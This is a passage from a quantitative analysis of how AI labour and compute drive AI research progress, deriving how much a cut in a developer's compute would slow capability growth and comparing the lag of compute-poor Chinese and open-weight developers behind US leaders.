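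METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of the evidence for that guess is secret because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's unredacted judgement that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The result surprised even specialists. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

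Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers for capability to grow twice as fast. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so software efficiency has to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which she widens to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find, so the figure may now be around 10. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, put their own speedup at about 12 times.

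Their answer allows a crude test of σ. Suppose researchers work 12 times as fast, experiment compute has stayed on its old path, and α is 0.45. Research would then be 5.9 times as fast with a σ of 2.58, 3.9 times as fast with a σ of 1 (Cobb-Douglas), and 2.8 times as fast with a σ of 0.7. With a σ of 0.1, it would speed up by less than a tenth. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 fits best with a σ a little below 1, though ideas getting harder to find would also reduce the gain. People are poor judges of their own speed, so the test can't distinguish 0.7 from 1. But both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates look unlikely if experiment compute did stay on its old path.

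### Whether extra experiment compute deserves the credit

Tadepalli thinks experiment compute did not stay there. Once AI makes researchers more productive, each chip they use for experiments becomes more valuable, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute.

Barlark uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also gives them K times the compute, research speeds up K-fold, with labour accounting for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his argument, applies this split to METR's 80 percent and attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to extra compute, leaving 20 percent unexplained.

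If the overall pace of progress doubled and these shares apply on a logarithmic scale, extra experiment compute alone made progress about 1.28 times as fast. Without that compute, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.56 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast.

AI's share of the combined gain depends on the price of compute. Tadepalli assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last, which he admits is probably false, because a company has to buy extra chips in a tight market or divert them from training runs and customers. If the cost rises steeply, a company adds less compute and AI accounts for more of the gain. But for AI's share to reach 80 percent, the cost of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75 percent even when the cost rises fourfold.

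METR's figure could also be right if Anthropic was slow to reallocate its chips. Anthropic would need to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading developer gave so little attention to how it divides its compute. A much larger exponent for labour would also make METR's figure more plausible, but developers spend less on research staff than on development compute, which is evidence against a larger exponent.

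This is an argument about what a sensible company would have done, with no direct data on what Anthropic did. Some related evidence is suggestive. One researcher told METR that the remaining bottlenecks were ideas and compute, no longer code. Anthropic's compute bill also grew steeply during 2026, though that total includes serving customers. METR may agree with much of this argument. It may have credited AI with the effect of the extra chips, reasoning that Anthropic would not have wanted them without AI researchers to use them.

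For a developer facing a cut, the two accounts differ less than they seem to. In both, labour helps substantially without more chips and helps more with them. But AI researchers that the developer would have had anyway do not offset a cut. With α still at 0.45, a developer that lost half its experiment compute in October 2026 might have kept progressing faster than it did in 2024, but about a quarter slower than it would have with all its chips. To make up the difference, it would need more labour than it had already planned to use, and AI labour requires chips.

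### The price of an improvement in labour and in chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a measured example of the trade-off between thinking and running experiments. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

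Two of the most prolific contestants set 25 of those records between them. They described six in detail, and spent an average of 24 hours on each, mostly on ideas that failed. Together, these six records made training 9.8 percent faster. A broader estimate for the later records is about 16 hours of work per 1 percent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which would put the difficulty parameter β near zero over that range. The estimate leaves out much of the background reading and earlier research that contestants drew on, so the true cost is probably higher.

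Computing cost far less than labour. Each of the two contestants spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all of their records, or around $300 per record, compared with $3,600 of labour per record. One said that ideas, not compute, had been the bottleneck. If spending shares indicate what each input contributes, α in this contest is below 0.1.

In most runs by AI agents, by contrast, experiments took 70 to 90 percent of the cost. Researchers gave agents built on six models the code behind the 78th record, 32 H100s and up to $10,000 each for running the model and its experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found improvements worth about 1.5 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. People would have needed an estimated $3,300 and $2,300 of labour, respectively, to find them. Much of this was tuning by trial and error. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, and the contest's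 maintainer judged only about half of its total gain good enough to keep.

At this scale, a developer can get a similar small improvement from a few days of a person's thought and a few hundred dollars of chips, or from several thousand dollars of chips and much less thought per experiment. Thought and compute therefore seem fairly easy to substitute for each other. But some of the difference in chip spending is waste, because the agents had all 32 chips available around the clock and little reason to economise.

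The contest also suits people who are short of compute. A full-scale test takes less than two minutes on one machine, so contestants never have to guess whether a small result will hold in a large run. Researchers at a leading developer face that problem constantly, so the α of 0.1 is weak evidence about them.

### Varying researchers' compute at random

None of this evidence comes from an experiment that varied researchers' compute and measured what they discovered. A large developer could run one by choosing half of its research teams at random, halving their experiment compute for three months, and comparing their discoveries with those of the other teams. A separate group would test each proposed improvement at the same large scale without knowing which team had found it, so that teams with less compute would not get credit for methods that work only in small runs.

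The difference between the two groups would give α. To estimate σ too, the developer would vary how much AI labour each team could use, independently of its experiment compute. If a team with half the chips and several times the AI labour kept up with the others, σ would be high. If the extra labour helped only the teams that had kept their chips, σ would be low.

The number of teams required is large but realistic. Suppose a team finds two improvements a quarter on average, and discoveries arrive independently. Distinguishing a 25 percent loss from a 50 percent loss by the usual statistical standards would take about 65 team-quarters in each group, or about 33 teams in total for a year. Distinguishing a 27 percent loss from the 14 percent implied by the Slack poll would take about five times as many. The real numbers would be higher, because a few improvements help far more than the rest.

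Teams would also have to stop lending each other chips and sharing results during the trial, which would itself slow research. A three-month trial would miss effects that build up over years, such as researchers losing their sense of which ideas work.

Developers already have some weaker evidence in their own records. Large training runs take chips away from research teams for weeks at a time, so a company could check whether those teams find less in the months that follow. The comparison is imperfect because the runs also take up researchers' time.

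## How lost discoveries and smaller training runs combine to delay capability

A developer that loses half its development compute does smaller training runs and makes fewer discoveries. Together, the two losses would probably make a given gain in capability take 1.5 to 1.9 times as long, provided compute does not grow afterwards.

That range comes from an estimate for a deeper cut. Researchers used a modified version of the AI Futures Model to compare two developers at the same capability level. One keeps its compute fixed from that point. The other loses 90 percent of its compute, with the cut spread evenly across experiments, AI researchers and training, and then keeps the remainder fixed. The developer with less compute progresses about 6 times more slowly, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8.

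The slowdown factor, N, is the time a developer needs to make a given capability gain after its compute is cut, divided by the time a developer with frozen compute needs for the same gain. N excludes the delay from freezing compute, because neither developer's compute is growing. If N is 6, a gain that takes two years on frozen compute takes twelve years after the cut.

### Old training compute and new methods

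Many models of AI progress calculate E by multiplying all the training compute a developer has used by its current software efficiency. These models include the original AI Futures Model, Epoch AI's GATE, and a model that Davidson built for Open Philanthropy to estimate how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. This method introduces little error while compute grows quickly, because recent training then makes up most of the total.

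It is inaccurate for a sudden cut. Suppose a developer has used 100 units of compute on training and S is 1, so E is 100. The developer was about to use another 100 units over the next year, but a tenfold cut leaves it with 10. During that year its researchers double S.

After the cut, the developer still has the model it trained earlier, and can go on improving it and using it for research. Dividing the whole total by ten therefore overstates the damage, since E then drops to 10 on the first day and reaches only 40 by the end of the year.

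The alternative is to add the new 10 units to the old total of 100, which gives 110 units at an S of 2, or an E of 220. Most of this gain is not real, because the developer has used the new methods on only 10 units of training. The calculation treats the other 100 as if the developer had retrained its old model with methods that did not exist when that model was trained.

The modified model avoids both errors by applying each improvement only to training that happens after it:

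dE/dt = S × T

T is the training compute a developer uses per year. In the example, the developer adds 10 units at an average S of about 1.5, so E rises from 100 to 115.

### How growth changes after the cut

Let r be the growth rate of E. It equals the amount a developer adds each year divided by the amount it already has:

r = S × T / E

Let g be the growth rate of S × T. The top of the fraction grows at rate g and the bottom at rate r, so r itself grows at the difference between them:

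dr/dt = r(g − r)

On the day of the cut, T falls by a factor of k while S and E stay the same, so r also falls by a factor of k. Growth then recovers if g is larger than r and keeps falling if g is smaller.

For example, suppose S and training compute were each growing fourfold a year, so E was growing 16-fold, and suppose α is 0.4 and β is 1. A tenfold cut followed by a freeze lowers the growth of E to about 1.32-fold a year. Growth then recovers only to about 1.38-fold a year, because improvements keep getting harder to find.

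There is no such recovery after compute is halved. Growth in S drops to fourfold a year, then slows further because training compute has stopped growing. But growth also slows at a developer that freezes its compute without cutting it. Measured at the same capability level, the gap between the two developers narrows from a factor of 2 toward about 1.6.

### Deriving the slowdown factor

The calculation compares the two developers at the same E, which they reach on different dates. Their AI researchers are equally capable at that point, so the developers differ only in compute and methods.

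The growth of software efficiency follows the same kind of rule as before, in which progress gets harder as S rises:

(dS/dt)/S = research effort / S<sup>β</sup>

At a given E, the developer with less compute has lower research effort by a factor of k<sup>α</sup>. It also has better methods than the other developer had at the same E, because it took longer to get there. If its S is m times as high, its next improvement is harder to find by a factor of m<sup>β</sup>. Its software therefore grows more slowly by a factor of k<sup>α</sup> × m<sup>β</sup>.

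In the long run, growth in E slows by that same factor. With training compute frozen and research effort constant, E ends up growing 1 + β times as fast as S. This multiple is the same for both developers, so it cancels out:

N = k<sup>α</sup> × m<sup>β</sup>

The value of m follows from r = S × T / E. At the same E, the developer that lost compute has a growth rate N times lower and a T that is k times lower, so its S must be k/N times as high. If it progresses at a fifth of the speed with a tenth of the training compute, for instance, its methods must be twice as efficient. Replacing m with k/N gives N<sup>1+β</sup> = k<sup>α+β</sup>, and so:

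N = k<sup>(α+β)/(1+β)</sup>

If β is very large, N is close to k. New methods are then so hard to find that nearly all further gains come from adding training compute, and the developer has k times less to add. If β is close to zero, N is close to k<sup>α</sup>, the factor by which research itself slows. Better methods are then no harder to find than earlier ones, so the developer's methods can improve enough to make up for its smaller supply of training compute.

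With α at 0.4 and β at 1, the exponent is 0.7, so N is about 5 for a tenfold cut in compute and about 1.6 for a halving. With α at 0.45, which Tadepalli also uses, N is 5.3 for the tenfold cut and 1.65 for the halving.

The formula describes the long run, and milestones close to the starting point take a larger multiple of their usual time. The table uses the example above and leaves out any speedup from AI researchers, which is one reason the times are so long.

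| Rise in E | Frozen without a cut | Halved, then frozen | Cut tenfold, then frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.3 years | 0.6 years (1.9 times as long) | 2.2 years (7.5 times) |
| Tenfold | 1.6 years | 2.7 years (1.7 times) | 9.2 years (5.9 times) |
| A hundredfold | 6.5 years | 10.7 years (1.7 times) | 34 years (5.3 times) |

A developer that loses half its compute just before an important milestone should expect the wait to nearly double. Its existing methods matter most over such a short period, and it can apply them to only half as much training.

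### How much depends on β

Forethought's *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the returns to software research, which are roughly 1/β, at a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That makes β about 0.83, with a range from 0.28 to 2.5. The next table also includes an α of 0.7, the top of the range Greenblatt finds plausible.

| β | Halving, α = 0.4 | Halving, α = 0.7 | Tenfold cut, α = 0.4 | Tenfold cut, α = 0.7 |
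|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.83 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 8.2 |

When compute is halved, every entry is between 1.4 and 1.9. The two parameters are poorly known, but they affect the combined delay less than they affect research alone, because part of the loss comes from training and doesn't depend on α.

β may not stay constant either. Forethought expects software to run into limits somewhere between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude beyond the point where AI can do all AI research. Near those limits, improvements would get much harder to find, β would in effect rise, and N would move toward k. A developer with less compute would also run into them at a lower capability level, since it relies more on good methods to get there.

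### Whether the training or the discoveries matter more

The formula splits neatly into two factors that multiply together:

N = k<sup>β/(1+β)</sup> × k<sup>α/(1+β)</sup>

The left-hand factor is the slowdown if only training compute falls, and the right-hand factor is the slowdown if only experiment compute falls. With α at 0.4 and β at 1, halving training compute alone gives a slowdown factor of 1.41, halving experiment compute alone gives 1.15, and halving both gives 1.62. In this case, losing training compute adds more than twice as much slowdown as losing discoveries.

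Halving experiments makes a given improvement in S take 1.32 times as long. The 1.15 is lower because a developer that loses only experiments keeps training at full speed. By the time it reaches a given E, it has used more training compute than it otherwise would have, so it can get there with less efficient methods. It therefore needs fewer improvements, and the ones it can skip are the hardest to find.

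The balance between the two losses changes if the difficulty of finding improvements rises more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an α-to-β ratio of about 0.95, so if α is 0.4, β is 0.42. Halving training compute then gives a factor of 1.23 and halving experiment compute gives 1.22, so the two losses are almost equal and N is about 1.5. For a tenfold cut, N is 3.8, close to the bottom of the published interval.

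The value of β matters for policies that limit only experiments or only training. If β is around 1, limiting experiments slows capability growth much less than limiting training by the same percentage. If β is below a half, the effects are similar.

### Where the sixfold figure comes from

The estimate of 6 is the median of many simulations with different parameter values, and the formula above approximates them. N depends little on the capability level at which the cut happens, staying between 5.2 and about 6 when the other parameters are at their median values.

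Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software efficiency (S) is growing today. If S is growing very fast relative to research effort, improvements can't be getting harder very quickly, which implies a low β and a small N. If S is growing slowly despite all the extra researchers and chips, β must be high, and a developer can't easily replace lost training compute with better methods. Published estimates of this growth rate vary so widely that an interval from 3.5 to 8 is, if anything, surprisingly narrow.

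The other important parameter is α, which the AI Futures Project based partly on polling researchers. An α of 0.4 with a β of 1 gives only 5. Getting 6 with the same β requires an α of about 0.56. A higher α is reasonable in these simulations because they mostly cover the period when AI does the research. In the model, coding labour is then so plentiful that experiment compute accounts for almost all of the remaining variation in research effort.

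The simulations give a smaller slowdown for an earlier cut because human researchers are still doing more of the work and can keep doing it without chips. The median slowdown is about 5 for a cut two years before the Automated Coder, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines as the point at which AI fully automates coding.

Progress has been faster than the original model's developers expected. When the model came out in December 2025, the lower figure might have seemed right for a cut made in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that AI researchers good enough for a company to prefer them to the best human team will probably arrive in 2027. Full automation of coding would presumably come no later than that, so a cut at the start of 2027 would precede it by less than two years. If they are right, the appropriate figure is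 between 5 and 6.

An N of 6 for a tenfold cut in compute corresponds to an exponent of 0.78. If the same exponent holds for smaller cuts, halving compute gives an N of about 1.7. The ends of the interval for the tenfold cut, 3.5 and 8, correspond to about 1.5 and 1.9 for a halving.

The exponent is probably a little lower for a halving than for a tenfold cut, because compute becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. With σ at 0.7, α starting at 0.45 and β at 1, N for a tenfold cut is 6.1, compared with 5.3 if α stays constant. For a halving, N is 1.67 instead of 1.65. Using a constant α therefore causes little error for a halving, but it matters for a tenfold cut.

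### If developers start each model from scratch

The flow model treats all of a developer's training as a single run that never ends. Developers do keep training existing models, especially with reinforcement learning, but some improvements require training a new model from scratch. For example, a new network design may be unable to use the old model's weights. The developer then has to build up E from zero, with less compute per year than before. The flow model therefore underestimates the harm from a cut.

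We can use the same formula, N = k<sup>α</sup> × m<sup>β</sup>, to estimate roughly how much this matters. If every model starts from scratch and every run lasts equally long, a developer with k times less compute needs methods k times as efficient to reach the same E, so m is k. If new methods improved all past training without using more compute, as they do when the old total stays in the multiplication, m would be 1. The table compares these cases with the flow model, again with α at 0.4 and β at 1.

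| How training adds up | Slowdown factor | Halving | Tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods also improve all past training | k<sup>α</sup> | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| One continuous run (the flow model) | k<sup>(α+β)/(1+β)</sup> | 1.6 | 5 |
| Every model from scratch, in runs of fixed length | k<sup>α+β</sup> | 2.6 | 25 |

Whether the modeller reduces the old total matters more than any plausible change in α. It also explains why multiplicative models can give such different answers about a cut.

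The figure of 25 is too pessimistic, because a developer short of compute can make its runs longer. To match a model from before a tenfold cut, it could combine methods 2.5 times as efficient with a run 4 times as long. If developers could extend their runs without limit, N would eventually be the same as in the flow model, even if they started every model from scratch.

But reaching that long run could take years. Suppose the last training run before the cut took four months and S had been growing fourfold a year. After a tenfold cut, the developer could match that model from scratch fastest by doing research for about eight months and then training for two and a half years. If its compute were halved instead, it could start training at once and finish in eight months.

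Few companies would commit to a training run of two and a half years. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than nine months are rarely worthwhile. That estimate assumes that waiting would bring much better methods, which is less true after a compute cut, but longer runs are also more likely to fail. A longer run is a realistic remedy when compute is halved, but after a tenfold cut the slowdown could be well above a factor of 6 if the developer needs to start training from scratch.

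Restarting at a smaller scale would also reduce the benefit of methods that work better at larger scale, such as mixture of experts in Davidson's example. A developer that continues its old run may avoid this loss, because most of the training is already done. The flow model omits the loss because it uses a single S for runs of every size.

### Where the developer lets the loss fall

A developer might also reduce the damage by cutting some uses of compute more than others. The simulations assume that experiments, AI researchers and training all lose the same share of their compute, but a policy may let the developer choose what to cut. For example, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a single limit on all compute that improves capabilities, including experiments, data generation, training and the company's own use of its models for research.

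Under such a limit, a developer could protect its final training runs by cutting other work more. If OpenAI had lost half of its 2024 development compute but kept its final runs at full size, the compute for everything else would have fallen 2.25-fold. With α at 0.4 and β at 1, N would then be about 1.18, compared with 1.62 for an even cut. This would not be possible with a tenfold cut, because the final runs took about a tenth of the budget and would use up roughly all the remaining compute.

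Final training runs still seem small enough to protect from compute cuts. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that its models have mostly used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, including the later training stages. A reply points out that the statement covers most, not all, of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. If an H100 performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $140 million, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter.

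The figure of 1.18 is probably too optimistic, though. By the same formula, a developer on frozen compute would progress fastest if it put about 70 percent of its development compute into training, but OpenAI put in about 10 percent. Perhaps it had good reasons that the formula leaves out, such as the higher cost of serving a larger model. Experiments may also be worth more than an α of 0.4 implies, or much of the other compute may really be used for a form of training, such as generating synthetic data for the next model. In any of these cases, cutting all non-training compute by more than half would hurt more than the formula suggests.

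A developer that can choose what to cut would do at least as well as one that must cut everything equally. When compute is halved, assuming an even cut may therefore overstate the delay, while assuming one continuous training run understates it.

### The cost of the freeze itself

N compares two developers whose compute has stopped growing, so it doesn't measure how long the one whose compute isn't cut takes. An earlier run of the AI Futures Model, which still multiplied total training compute by S, gives a rough estimate. With Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters at the time, AI would fully automate coding in 2030 if compute kept growing. If both experiment and training compute stopped growing at the start of 2027, this would happen in 2039, twelve years later instead of three.

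The fourfold delay comes from slower software progress and from training compute that stops growing. In the model, about 70 percent of the growth in research effort comes from growing experiment compute. Without that growth, software growth would eventually fall to about 30 percent of its usual rate, but the fall is gradual, so the average over the first twelve years is closer to half. The halt in training compute growth roughly halves the remaining capability growth.

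In the same model, stopping growth at the start of 2029 has a much smaller effect, because the developer already has most of the compute and methods it needs. Coding automation takes 2.2 years from that point instead of 1.2, arriving in March 2031. The step from there to superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task, would take about four years instead of 1.33.

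These dates are older than the forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in November 2026. If full automation is now only about a year away, a freeze in early 2027 would resemble the 2029 case more than the 2027 one. Halving compute at the start of such a freeze would lengthen the 2.2 years to about 3.7 with an N of 1.7, or up to 4.4 if the milestone is close enough for the full factor of 2 to apply. These figures are rough because they combine two versions of the model.

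If compute keeps growing after the cut, N no longer applies. When S and training compute each grow fourfold a year, training from more than six months ago makes up only a quarter of E, so most of E soon comes from training done after the cut. If training compute is halved and S stays on its old path, E is unchanged on the day of the cut. It is lower than it would have been without the cut by a factor of 1.6 after six months and 1.9 after a year. Simple multiplication gives a factor of 2 throughout, so the two methods nearly agree after a year.

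Lost discoveries add to this delay over the following years until the developer is six months behind, which matches the delay implied by the equations of Whitfill and colleagues. Halving compute therefore delays the developer by a fixed number of months if compute then keeps growing as before, but if compute stays frozen, the delay grows with each further milestone.

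## What developers with far less compute have achieved

No leading developer has halved its compute as an experiment, but some developers have always had much less than the leaders. US export controls limit the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, yet their models still score close to the best American ones. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the gap between the two countries' top models "has closed almost completely". This appears at first to be strong evidence that compute matters little.

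Comparing developers with different amounts of compute is a flawed natural experiment. Nobody assigned the chips at random, and the companies also differ in staff, funding and products. Those with fewer chips can study whatever the others release. The usual comparison is between the leader and whichever follower is doing best at the time, which leaves out the developers with few chips that fell further behind.

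### How much less compute they have

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. At least one of the two therefore spent less than a twentieth of what Anthropic did. OpenAI outspent the two companies by even more.

Other Chinese developers are not so far behind in compute. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but that a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The gap between developers is presumably smaller in part because more companies share the American total.

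The amount of compute available to the Chinese developers in these comparisons is uncertain. Companies can rent chips through cloud providers, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. That sum is large compared with the budgets of companies like MiniMax.

### How many months behind they are

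Most studies of the lag look at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the best are Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when its weights were released in November. The lag grows by a day every day until the next release, so launch-day figures make followers look closer than they usually are.

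Other measurements give longer lags. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026 and seven months for Chinese models since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months for the Chinese models. The four-month figure depends on the method. It corresponds to a gap of 8 index points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points takes about seven months. Because new models arrive in jumps, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst has to choose whether to count from the leading model just above the follower's score, count from the one just below it, or fit smooth lines through both groups.

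The choice of tests matters more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, chosen in advance and including unpublished tests, it was about eight months behind. It came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78 percent on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages.

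Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *how far behind are open models*, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones, and the results were similar for Chinese models alone. The researchers suspect the difference arises because developers fail to remove all the test questions from their training data, or tune their models to the tests. Some of this probably affects private tests too, so the gap on real work may be larger. However, evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve a slightly degraded version, and this can make the gap look larger than it is.

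The lag also varies by subject. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when it came out. But it scored 32.2 percent on a joint British and American government test of hacking ability, while leading US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

All these lags are measured from public release dates, and leading developers delay releasing their models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that if Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Followers also delay releases, but perhaps for less time.

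AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months. That seems about right for public releases, though the more trustworthy tests suggest about eight months or slightly more.

### What their own compute would predict

If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a follower that always has a tenth of the leader's compute has today what the leader had 20 months ago. Under the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, if the follower borrows nothing, its capability eventually trails the leader's by the same amount. With threefold growth, the lag is about 25 months.

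A follower that gets all the leader's methods immediately and for free has the same S as the leader, so the two differ only in training compute. If the leader's S and compute each grow fourfold a year, E grows 16-fold a year, and a tenfold shortfall in training compute puts the follower only ten months behind. The table gives the expected lag in months for several compute gaps.

| Compute gap | Own methods, compute growing 4x a year | Own methods, 3x a year | Leader's methods, 4x a year | Leader's methods, 3x a year |
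|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 11 | 14 | 5 | 7 |
| Tenfold | 20 | 25 | 10 | 13 |
| Twentyfold | 26 | 33 | 13 | 16 |

The observed lags of three to ten months are shorter than every predicted lag for a developer that relies on its own methods. Such a developer should be much further behind, especially if the true compute gap is tenfold. But if the developer can use the leader's methods and the gap is Parrack's 3.5-fold, the predicted lag is five to seven months, which is close to the observed range. So the followers may have succeeded because methods spread quickly, even if compute is important.

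Zhipu is a useful case because its compute gap is better documented. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that on hacking tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. Zhipu has less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute, so at the table's rate of software efficiency growth, it should have been at least ten months behind even with all of Anthropic's methods. Efficiency may be growing faster than that. At tenfold a year, the minimum lag would be between seven and eight months. If efficiency isn't growing faster than the table assumes, Zhipu must have had some further help.

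A better test would be whether followers fall further behind when their compute gap widens, but the data are too poor to run it. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much. Ihle and colleagues find that the lag has grown since January 2025, while the British institute finds that the lag on hacking tasks has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

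### What followers get from the leaders

Developers who are behind save the most research when they learn that an approach works. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several other developers had their own within months. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Cloutier and colleagues, using tests they chose themselves, count the gap as closed only when an updated R1 came out, eight and a half months after OpenAI's first release. That is less than half the 20 months expected from a tenfold shortfall in compute.

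Cloutier and colleagues see the same cycle in each period of language models. A leader makes an advance, other developers work out how it was done, and the gap closes. In the current period of AI agents, a Moonshot model matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after six months.

Copying methods still takes compute, as the large experiment budgets of MiniMax and Zhipu suggest. Epoch AI notes that even a perfect copy requires a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the leaders keep improving their models. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. DeepSeek has invented methods of its own, and Barnett's catalogue includes some of those used in DeepSeek-V3. But modern language models, the rules for scaling them up, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have always had plenty of chips.

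Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them. Some have left OpenAI for smaller rivals such as France's Mistral AI, though others move the opposite way. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Lower pay lets a follower hire more researchers for the same money, so a developer with a tenth of the compute may have far more than a tenth of the staff. If labour can partly replace experiments, the additional researchers also shorten the lag.

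### Training on stronger models' answers

A follower can also send the leader's models a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (pieces of words). DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass much of the reasoning ability of its own R1 model on to smaller models.

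The compute saved by distillation is hard to measure because it varies so much between tests. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, their scores on graduate-level science questions rose as much as they would have with several times the pre-training compute. On a mathematics test, the gain was equivalent to more than a hundred times the compute. Savings across a broad range of abilities seem to be smaller. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

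Even a threefold saving would reduce a tenfold shortfall in training compute to about 3.3-fold. For a follower that also has the leader's methods, this would cut the expected lag from 10–13 months to 5–7 months. A tenfold shortage of chips is therefore consistent with the observed lag if followers can borrow both methods and training data.

Distillation has limits. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time and scored 71.5 percent on the science questions, but the smallest model DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored 33.8 percent. Followers also need to run their own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning on a wide range of tasks. And a leader can keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers.

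### Spending the chips on fewer things

Company-wide spending may exaggerate the gap in the compute behind any one model. Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI was pursuing "side quests" such as web browsers while Anthropic concentrated on coding agents. A follower can focus on even fewer products, and it may have fewer customers to serve. If a leader puts half its compute into development, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's total compute puts in three-quarters, the leader has less than seven times as much development compute. No published figures show how far this applies to Chinese developers in general, and MiniMax, at least, spends part of its budget on video models.

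A follower can also look better than it is by concentrating on coding and mathematics. Benchmarks are full of both, so it will do well on them, but it may do worse at everything else. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests.

### What would happen without a leader to follow

The AI Futures Project estimates that if American developers halted, China would take about a year to catch up, even though it is only four to eight months behind. Catching up would take longer than the lag because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would stop the supply of new models and algorithms.

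The estimate of a year is a judgement, but it is plausible because it falls between the results of two calculations. Both assume that the follower already has all the leader's methods, has to find every further improvement itself and increases its compute fourfold a year, with α and β both at 0.45. It would match the halted leader after about 7 months if it started with 3.5 times less compute, and after about 14 months if it started with ten times less.

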